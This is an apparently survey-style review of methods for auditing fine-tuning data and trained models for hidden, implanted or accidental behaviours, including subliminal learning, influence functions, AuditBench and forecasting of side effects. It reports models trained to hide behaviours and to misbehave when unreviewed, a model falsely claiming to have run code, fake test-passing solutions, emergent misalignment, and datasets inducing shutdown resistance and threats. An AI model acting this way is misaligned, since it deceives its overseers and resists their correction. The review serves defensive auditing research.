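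To explain why colours and styles did not appear, the researchers looked at how the change was spread over the prompt. Much of what a student learns amounts to a steering vector added to every token. Adding this vector to the original model, without any training, also produced more cats. A small change to every word can produce an animal, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the word "dress", and the style of a picture on the word "picture". This is only part of the explanation, because the colour still did not appear when the researchers added a colour student's vector to the noun alone, at eight times its normal size.

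Students mainly picked up the teacher's subject rather than its opinion of that subject. Students of teachers that hated cats also produced more cat pictures than the original model, though the increase was smaller than for students of cat-loving teachers. When the subject was owls or crimson, the students' representations of unrelated images moved towards it whether the teacher loved it, hated it or only thought about it.

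### Reading the trait from the weights

Amjith and colleagues also devised a way to find the trait without looking at pictures or at the number data. Their weight lens compares the changes that training made to the model's weights with the directions in which the original model represents different words. The score of a word w is

s(w) = Σ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖², summed over the weight matrices m

where τ_w is the word's direction and ΔW_m is the change to one matrix. A high score means that training has made the model better able to push its internal activity along that word's direction.

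The researchers scored 12,688 English words for each of 30 students with animal or colour traits. The right word ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. When another word ranked first, it was usually close in meaning, such as "kitten" for cat students and "turquoise" for teal. Colour traits barely affected the generated pictures, but the right word still ranked first for 14 of the 15 colour students. Ranking possible favourites by the students' own answers was much less accurate.

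The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no hidden trait, so the researchers had to detect traits by comparing the scores with those of students trained on neutral numbers. This comparison separated the two groups almost perfectly. The method struggled when teachers hated something. For 19 such students, the top words were negative ones like "coward", and the hated thing never made the top ten. A modified version, which removed each top word's direction before searching again, found the hated thing for 10 of the 19. All these traits were simple and easy to name, and an auditor could miss one that no listed word or phrase describes.

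### From counting shapes to choosing photographs

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) used training data that included images. They fine-tuned one teacher to choose photographs of a particular animal, and a control teacher to choose that animal only half the time. They then gave both teachers pictures of coloured shapes. Each teacher counted the shapes and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. With four shapes, for example, any numbers from 25 to 49 were correct.

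The researchers kept 8,000 pictures for which both teachers had followed the rules, and trained a student on each teacher's numbers. They then showed the students six photographs of different animals and asked neutral questions, such as which one they would keep.

Of the many combinations of animal and model, pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed the largest effect. The control student chose the panda 30.5% of the time and the other student 40.4%. When the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always writing the most probable one, the difference fell from 9.9 points to 1.6. Other animals and models gave mixed results. The effect was weaker still for preferences about features of faces, such as beards or hats. In the main test of five features, the estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most of the confidence intervals included zero.

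Both students saw identical pictures of shapes, so the signal must have been in the numbers, where it would have been hard to find. In the data for lions, the two teachers wrote the same number in 69% of positions, and each number was about equally common in both sets. The panda-loving teacher's student also explained its choice in words closer to the teacher's than the control student's were, even when all three chose the same photograph.

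### What an audit of one modality can say about another

A hidden preference in text data is a reason to test how the resulting model handles images, at least when teacher and student share a base model. One kind of test can also reveal a trait that another misses. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal when researchers sampled their answers, but their representations of unrelated pictures had moved towards owls. With colours, by contrast, the generated pictures showed almost no sign of the preference, but the researchers found the word using the weight lens.

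A clean audit result is much less informative, because fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports that three audio models complied with more harmful spoken requests after fine-tuning on harmless spoken questions. After training on a random three quarters of one dataset, Audio Flamingo 3's compliance rate rose from 7.7% to 24.6%, Qwen2.5-Omni's from 0.2% to 11.0%, and Kimi-Audio's from 4.6% to 32.7%. However, Kimi-Audio had become slightly safer after training on half of the data.

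The researchers warn that standard tests with written requests would not detect this damage. Training on transcripts of the same questions had a different effect from training on the recordings, and the difference varied between models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the damage was more closely related to how the recordings sounded than to what the speakers said, so an auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed the more important property.

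## Can a brittle feature be found in a trained model and traced to its data?

An auditor can test a trained model's behaviour directly instead of predicting it from the data. Non-robust features in an image classifier are easy to detect this way, because ordinary attacks exploit them. Incidental cues in a language model are harder to find, since almost any property of a prompt could be one. Tracing either kind to particular training examples is even harder.

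### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test gives a model two versions of the same task that differ only in the suspected cue. Murray and colleagues did this by adding LaTeX to mathematics problems without changing the questions. Suppose the same edit to 200 problems turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. If the cue made no difference, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance in only about two tests in a thousand.

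Such a result proves that the edit changes what this model does on these tasks, but not that the cue alone is responsible, because the edit may also have made the questions harder. Running the same pairs on a model with different training helps to rule that out. The test covers only the cues that someone thought to vary.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show how much an audit depends on suspecting the right cue. They trained five small models to misbehave, for instance by leaving obvious dangers out of their advice, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. An auditor who tested prompts with and without that clause should quickly see the difference. The researchers also tried ten general methods of drawing out hidden behaviour without the clause, collecting 100 responses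 per model for each method. Under these methods, the five models misbehaved no more often than controls trained to behave well. A search tool such as SURF can suggest cues to test, but it also has to come across the right one.

Researchers can also make the paired change in the training data, as Murray and colleagues did with the invention questions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with small GPT-2 models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One test was whether a model preferred "I'm not playing anymore" to the ungrammatical "I'm playing anymore". The model trained on all the text chose correctly 86% of the time. A model trained without the sentences that showed words like "anymore" in their proper setting chose correctly 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

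Facts were harder to remove. For each fact that a model trained on Wikipedia had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, and often those that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost only 261 of about 660 facts. A model can therefore keep a behaviour even after the examples that most obviously teach it are removed.

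### Influence functions

Testing every example by retraining without it would take as many training runs as there are examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the results from a single trained model, using a technique from statistics. If a model has trained on n examples, removing example z changes its loss (its measured error) on a test input by about

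change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly, and ∇L(test) does the same for the test input. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Dividing by H gives an example more influence where the rest of the data constrains the weights less. A positive result means z helped with the test input. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), removing such an example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

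Suppose 100 training sentences in the inference datasets contain the word "nobody", and 90 of them are labeled contradiction (y = 1) while the other 10 are not (y = 0). A model with a single weight θ outputs θ for every such sentence. Training it with the loss ½(θ − y)² gives θ = 0.9, and H equals 1. For a test sentence that contains "nobody" but is not a contradiction, the gradient is 0.9. In the training data, the gradient is −0.1 for each contradiction and 0.9 for each counterexample.

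| Sentences removed | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One contradiction | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| One counterexample | +0.0081 | +0.0082 |
| 80 contradictions | −0.072 | −0.28 |

The estimates for single sentences are almost exact. But the contradictions cause the error together, and each has only a ninth of the influence of a counterexample, so an auditor who ranked the sentences by the size of their influence would see the ten harmless counterexamples first. The estimates for 80 contradictions also add up to only about a quarter of their real effect. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, explain that removing a large group can change the weights too much for this kind of estimate to be accurate. Their correction brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

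The formula also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. These assumptions hold for simple models such as logistic regression, where Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining on handwritten digits. Large neural networks usually violate both, and H is far too big to calculate in full, so every method for language models has to approximate or avoid it.

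### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, learned the effects of training examples from a huge number of retrainings. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a different random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image, they recorded the margin, meaning how far the score for the right class exceeded the highest score for a wrong one. Then they fitted a simple sum:

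predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θⱼ, summed over the training images j in that half

If training image j has a weight of 0.1, including it raises the predicted margin by 0.1. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, on the assumption that most training images do not matter for any one test image.

This sum's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of training on new random subsets. It also identified which training images a prediction depended on. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the dataset, made models get the answer wrong. Mislabelling 35 chosen training images had the same effect.

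Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so training all 300,000 took about 1,400 GPU-hours. That is practical for classifiers trained on small photographs, but nobody could fine-tune a large language model 300,000 times. A datamodel also describes what a training procedure does on average, so it cannot explain a quirk of one network, such as the bugs that Nakkiran and Crawford studied.

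### Attribution in language models

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid both the approximations and the mass retraining. Their method works backwards through every step of one training run to calculate exactly how slightly changing each example's weight would affect the result. They tested it on Gemma 2B, a small language model, fine-tuned with LoRA on three instruction datasets. When they removed a random 1% of the examples and retrained, the model's losses on test questions had a correlation of 0.97 with the method's predictions, while two leading older methods did no better than guessing.

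The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for each test question. In principle, an auditor could combine many prompts into one measurement of a behaviour and run the calculation only once. Common cues are a bigger problem, because accuracy declined as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%. For example, the pattern behind Tülu 3's phrase "I hope it is correct" appears in more than a tenth of its fine-tuning examples.

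Predicting a loss is also different from finding examples that a person would recognise as the cause. Sindlinger and colleagues confirmed by retraining which sentences taught their models a property, then checked whether influence methods that need less computation ranked those sentences highly. They looked at the ten most influential sentences for each test. With the best method, up to 86% had the relevant property when the test concerned phrases like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for words like "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A plain keyword search did worse on facts but found the sentences with "himself" and similar words every time.

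Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". Others look like faults in the method. For facts, 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the way they scaled the scores. For some kinds of grammar, the methods also worked well only when the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version of the test from its influence on the right one. An auditor needs a matched pair to do that, and so must already suspect a particular feature.

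Their models were small, and they scored only a sample of about five million sentences, yet repeating all the experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours. The results may improve with scale, but earlier work they cite gives little evidence of this for tracing facts to documents. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

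Attribution can still be useful without a perfect ranking. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing small sets of influential examples predictably reduced misaligned behaviour in fine-tuned models. Standard influence functions tended to find examples with similar syntax, whereas a version based on a model's internal representation of a concept found examples closer in meaning. The concept-based version is more helpful for tracing malice or flattery, but an auditor tracing an incidental cue may need the examples with similar wording.

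### Auditing a model without its data

Outside auditors often have a model but not its training data. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted hidden behaviours in 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing methods for this situation. The 14 behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

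An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
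| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that inspect a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The agent did not always use good evidence well. In one case, the autoencoder picked out features about programming competitions, which pointed towards the model's habit of writing fake solutions that only pass the given tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. Extra tools could also distract the agent. For example, models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

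These rates give little information about false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could guess ten times. Much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available, so a newer agent might use the same tools better.

If the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, comparing the two can reveal a lot. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

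δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original) at token j

They translated this difference into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged version of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation produced words about cooking, and the model's answers read like a baking manual.

An agent with these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, while an agent without them did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent with the results worked that out before asking the model any questions.

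The traces seem to come from whatever all the fine-tuning examples have in common. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind used for chat assistants left little or no trace. The method therefore suits narrow datasets much better than a mixture like Tülu 3's.

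### Behaviours a model learns suspiciously fast

Kane and colleagues' own method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, starts from examples of a suspected behaviour instead of a suspected trigger. The auditor trains the model on those examples but lets only a small, randomly chosen share of its trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer weights to start showing it openly. The measure is

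R = score after training a fraction p of the weights / score after training all of them

If the behaviour scores 60 out of 100 after training a tenth of the weights and 80 after training all of them, R is 60/80, or 0.75. The number of weights trained has to be large enough for the model to learn something, but small enough that not every model would learn the behaviour.

With 5% of the weights, all five models that misbehaved without review picked up their own behaviour faster than the controls did. The method also separated seven AuditBench-style models from the original Qwen3 14B, using examples that were merely related to the implanted behaviour, but the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

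They then tested two behaviours that nobody had implanted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with 15% to 25% of the trainable weights, but two other models did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it has not. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for two others, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

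These are the most relevant results for features that arise by accident, but they may have another explanation. Safety training presumably discourages anger and drug recommendations, so Qwen might learn them slowly whether or not it has a hidden tendency towards them. Kane and colleagues do not report how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also does not reveal what triggers the behaviour or which data taught it. A single run took about 15 to 90 GPU-minutes on the smallest models and about an hour on Gemma, but an auditor needs several runs for every behaviour on the list.

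### Examining the data and the model together

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the fine-tuning data and the model before and after training. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, had to catch customers who use a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. It rated each case from 0 to 10 for risk. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight attacks, chosen to get past ordinary content filters, and on each of five harmless fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of attack audits the agent flagged at three permitted false-alarm rates.

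| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data was much more useful than questioning the models, mainly because the agent learned from the data what to ask. For example, it could add a trigger phrase found in the data to a safety test. The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models. If none are allowed, the rate drops to 6.2%. Combining ten audits may be more dependable. When the agent could only read the data and question the models, this raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

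Even if the agent wrongly flags only 1% of harmless fine-tuning jobs, false alarms can outnumber the attacks it catches. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were attacks, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag 99 harmless jobs.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One of the datasets treated as harmless was Alpaca, which often weakens a model's refusals, and the agent sometimes detected this. Egler and colleagues counted these flags as errors because nobody had intended any harm, but someone auditing for side effects would want to know about them. The agent did worst with misalignment transmitted through number lists. When it did flag those, it often did so because instructions to reply only with numbers looked like an attempt to get around the safeguards.

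### Planted and unplanted behaviours

Researchers implant behaviours so that they know the right answer when they score an audit. It is doubtful that the scores carry over to behaviours nobody planted, since they do not even carry over between different ways of implanting the same behaviour. AuditBench's best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and were less strongly trained not to confess it. On models that had learned it from conversations and were more strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 points.

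Accidental features will probably also be harder to find than implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerge more diffusely, and Minder and colleagues found that traces fade when the training data are varied, as ordinary post-training data are. A person can usually describe an implanted behaviour in a sentence, whereas Claude Haiku's denial of correct sums followed no clear pattern.

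Accidental cues should be easier to find in one respect, though, because nobody has trained the model to hide them, so they can appear in ordinary use. Tülu 3's denials of real inventions and ChatGPT's goblins are better evidence than implanted behaviours are that people can trace an accidental habit to its source. In both cases, the investigators started from behaviour that was already visible. Kane's two natural examples were also already known, one from long conversations and the other from a large search over prompts. They show that the method can confirm a suspicion, but not yet that it can discover a behaviour nobody has seen.

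## Can people or language models tell from a dataset what it will teach?

The methods in the last section need a trained model. An auditor who has only the data must predict how a model trained on it will behave. This is hardest for side effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour outside the subject of the training data.

### Insecure code, old bird names and business skills

The best-known case is the training on insecure code mentioned earlier, which Jan Betley and colleagues first tried in 2025. After this training, GPT-4o answered unrelated questions by talking about harming people and taking over the world, a result they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions fixed in advance.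 They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tested, only two with over 200 billion parameters showed it consistently.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict that training a model on insecure code would change its answers about everything else. A programmer reading the data could easily have seen that the code was unsafe, but this effect was hard to foresee. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once the share of bad examples reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. If a quarter of the examples are bad, a random sample of 20 has only about a 0.3% chance of missing them all. The user's request matters as well as the code. In a comparison dataset that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also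 uses, the user asks for the vulnerabilities as part of security research, and training on it did not have the same effect.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a second case, in which the data look more harmless. Betley's group trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with outdated names for American birds, using 208 names from an 1838 book. The model began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

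Both datasets were used in experiments, but a third case involved a commercial product. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset that looked like ordinary post-training data, and found only after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

Even an auditor who suspects a side effect may not be able to tell how strong it will be. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could use the original model's internal activity to predict which questions would draw the worst answers, but found that putting the same content in another format, such as medical advice rewritten as code, cut misalignment by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good and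 bad responses differed in length. The amount of training matters too. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment in open models, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught.

### Measuring effect, naturalness and surprise

A few dozen known cases are too few to test whether anyone can predict side effects. Yaowen Ye and colleagues therefore built a much larger collection, DSSE-1, described in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to produce thousands of candidate datasets, most with about 150 requests and responses, and kept the 6,575 that shifted a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, towards one of eight behaviours. Four of these came from a version of logit-linear selection. The behaviours include threatening the user, resisting shutdown, treating drinking and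 driving as normal, answering like a person from the nineteenth century, and favouring academic careers over industry.

To measure a dataset's effect, they fine-tuned the model on it and asked it 75 to 96 questions designed for the behaviour being tested. Most of the questions designed for drinking and driving, for example, ask how to enjoy a commute or plan a night out. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and the average was the dataset's score. The dataset counted if its score was above the likely range for the original model and at least three answers showed some sign of the behaviour.

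One dataset consists of friendly answers to everyday questions, such as what to make from a cooked chicken and frozen peas, or why we carry the one when adding. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". The trained model scored 0.224 for drinking and driving, compared with 0.102 for the original model. Many effects were smaller. One dataset was counted as teaching the model to threaten users because of three answers out of 96.

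Naturalness means how much a dataset looks like real post-training data. A language model compared the datasets for each behaviour in pairs, with each dataset taking part in 16 comparisons. The researchers then gave every dataset a strength s that best explained the results:

P(A looks more natural than B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

They reported the strength, s, as a rating similar to a chess rating, 1500 + 400 log₁₀ s. A dataset rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. Single verdicts were unreliable. When the judge picked a dataset in both presentation orders, its two picks differed 42% of the time. The combined ratings were much more stable. Many of the datasets rated as high as real Tülu 3 data, while Betley's insecure code rated far lower.

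Surprise means that a reader fails to predict the side effect. In the multiple-choice version, three GPT-5.6 models each read the whole dataset and picked one of the eight behaviours, and the surprise score was the share that picked wrongly. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets, compared with 67% expected from random guessing, so a language model with a list of options can often find the right one. The researchers set no minimum for surprise, and many of the datasets are not very surprising by this measure.

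A real auditor has no such list. In the open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 could suggest up to four possible side effects for each dataset. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for 37%. For another 19%, none of its guesses matched at all.

### What researchers could predict

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour, chosen to range from easy to hard for the language models. Each participant judged eight of these datasets, plus a ninth that openly showed its behaviour, as an attention check. For each dataset, participants saw ten examples, could open the rest, and chose one of the eight behaviours. Four people failed the attention check, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

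Most of the datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours, which complicates the scoring. The researchers found this out only after the study. They retrained the model twice on each of the 64 datasets and counted a behaviour as present if it appeared both times. On average, about four behaviours counted as correct answers for each dataset, so a random guess would be right about half the time. Under the stricter scoring they had planned, only the behaviour the search had targeted was correct, so a random guess would be right one time in eight.

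| Who predicted | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

The participants beat chance by 13 percentage points under one scoring and 8 under the other. The 95% confidence intervals were about 14 points wide, so the advantage is probably real but small.

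The last row of the table follows from the study's finding that 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist shutdown. Someone who predicted resistance for every dataset, without reading any of them, would have scored higher than the researchers did. Ye and colleagues think resistance is so common because almost any fine-tuning makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

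GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% depends heavily on the same answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made three predictions for each dataset, 192 in all, and named the intended behaviour in 110. In 64 of the other 82, it predicted that the trained model would resist shutdown, and 44 of those 64 counted as correct. This 69% success rate is about what the same prediction would get on datasets picked at random. The 57% for intended behaviours is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could learn something from the data, and it is still far above the participants' 21%.

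The comparison was not quite equal, because the language models read every example, while the participants looked beyond the first ten in only 35% of trials and spent a median of 2.6 minutes per trial. The study shows that experts do badly when they skim a dataset, as most people probably would. It is unknown whether they would do better if they spent an hour reading all 150 examples. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three language models, was the most accurate on some kinds of dataset, but smaller models beat it on others.

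The study also tested whether the automatic scores match human judgement. Participants scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three language models had read correctly, but 5 points above on those that all three had misread. The same datasets thus tend to be hard for both people and language models. Participants also did worse on the datasets that looked most natural, scoring 7 points above chance, compared with 22 on the least natural. When participants compared datasets for naturalness, they agreed with the automatic judge 54% of the time, disagreed 23% of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining cases.

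### Do the effects last, and do they carry over?

Reading the data would not be enough to predict a side effect that appeared in only one model. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour increased in all five. This happened for 53% of the most surprising datasets and 84% of those whose effects the language models had predicted correctly. The datasets that an auditor is most likely to misread are therefore also the ones whose effects depend most on the model.

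These figures probably overstate how unusual the datasets are. The researchers later found that ordinary post-training data could also push some of the behaviours above their threshold, so some of the apparent carry-over may result from nearly any fine-tuning of these models. For DSSE-1.1, an extended collection with 18 behaviours, they trained 40 models on random samples of Tülu 3's data and required each new dataset to have a clearly larger effect than those samples did.

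Some effects also disappeared on retraining. When the researchers retrained the model on 540 datasets from the extended collection, 66% passed the stricter test again. One likely reason is chance: the researchers had used a second judge to confirm each effect, but it scored the same answers from the same training run, so a dataset that crossed the threshold by luck could pass both checks. Most of the datasets that failed the second time had weak effects to begin with.

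All the datasets are artificial and tiny compared with the mixtures developers use, and the tests covered only single questions and answers. The collection is good evidence that ordinary-looking data can have side effects that readers miss. But because it came from a search for such effects, it gives no estimate of how often developers' data has them.

### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

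The models and people in that study knew that every dataset had a side effect. Ye and colleagues left out the option "none of the above" because the language models chose it too often in an early trial. But a developer mainly needs to know whether a dataset will have a side effect at all.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters can tell from a fine-tuning dataset which failures it will teach a model. Each of their more than 5,000 forecasting questions names a model, a dataset and a failure such as flattery or deception. The forecaster gives the probability that training will make the failure clearly more common, by more than harmless training data would. To get the answers, they fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets of about 1,000 examples and gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions for every failure. They then tested forecasters on questions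 about the five most capable models and datasets held back for testing. The failure had increased in about 22% of these test cases.

Language models did poorly when simply asked to predict whether training on a dataset would increase a failure. The main measure was how often a model gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Current models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and they scored 0.45 when each forecast the effect of training on itself.

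A method that splits the task into parts did better. A language model first searches the dataset for patterns that could corrupt a model and writes a report. A second step scores how consistently the data push towards each failure. The forecast then combines four numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b))

Here α is how often this failure increased in earlier training runs, γ is the data's score for this failure, B is the data's highest score for any failure, and b is how often the model fails before training. The weights w come from earlier runs on weaker models. This method scored 0.80 and was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each outcome.

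The combined method's probabilities were also more accurate than a constant forecast of 22%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for the constant forecast (lower is better). When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers to combine itself, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. Language models can evidently extract useful information from a dataset, but they are bad at turning it into a probability without a record of past results.

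The formula relies almost entirely on B, the strongest push towards any failure, so it is better at detecting that a dataset is generally harmful than at predicting which failure will follow. This fits the finding that the datasets in DSSE-1 tend to cause several behaviours at once.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Many of Chen and colleagues' datasets contained answers written to show a failure, either alone or mixed into ordinary conversations, so a careful reader had something to find. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well on answers with no visible failure, such as ones about frozen peas. The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match how it behaves in conversation.

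The last point matters when developers use the forecasts to clean data. Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On the multiple-choice questions, the four models trained on the remaining data became less misaligned than those trained on all of it, but they did not consistently do better than models trained after the same number of examples had been deleted at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage over using all the data was too small to distinguish from noise.

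### Why examples cannot be judged one at a time

Most filters score the risk of each example separately and remove those that score above some limit. This assumes that a harmful dataset must contain examples that look harmful, and that an example's risk doesn't depend on what else the model trains on.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a screen like those used in practice and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found that the same examples can have little effect on their own but a much larger effect alongside other, clean data.

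The first result means that a set of examples may be unsafe as a whole even if each example has a low score. The problem can lie in how the examples are distributed, as with the skewed labels in the inference datasets. Lowering the score limit does not solve this, because it mostly removes examples that look bad for other reasons.

The second result is a more serious problem because it means no fixed r(z) can be right. The risk must depend on both the example and the rest of the data, r(z, D). Even adding clean data could make an earlier approval out of date, much as formal wording became a cue for code only once Tülu 3's datasets were mixed.

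Data added later can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues saw this both with mixtures and when they trained GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code. With a system prompt about coding, the model still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight usual test questions.

An auditor therefore has to judge the final mixture in the form the model will train on. This is a much larger task than any of these forecasters has attempted. GPT-5.6 Sol read about 150 examples at a time, and Chen and colleagues' auditor sampled 100 to 200 from a dataset of 1,000, which is tiny compared with a mixture like Tülu 3's.

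## Can interpretability tools show what a dataset will teach before training?

People and language models try to forecast side effects by reading a dataset. Another approach is to run the text through the model that will be trained on it and record which of the model's internal features activate. This works most naturally with preference data, where each prompt has a chosen response and a rejected one. If a feature is active more often in the chosen responses, preference training will probably strengthen whatever the feature represents. TURF also counted attributes in training data, but it used a language model's descriptions of them rather than the internal activity of the model to be trained.

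Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Anatomy of Post-Training* to examine the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci. Goodfire, the company behind the research, says in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it is building the method into a commercial product, Silico, so it has a financial interest in the results.

### How a sparse autoencoder supplies the features

At every token, Llama 3.1 8B represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers in each layer. Because of superposition, a single number rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features, drawn from a much larger set. *DSPA* (2026) gives the usual form:

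f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the model's activity, f lists the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h from those features. The function σ sets weak or negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of f at zero. If h is three times the direction for legal language plus twice the direction for French, a good autoencoder would give two features the values 3 and 2 and leave the rest at zero.

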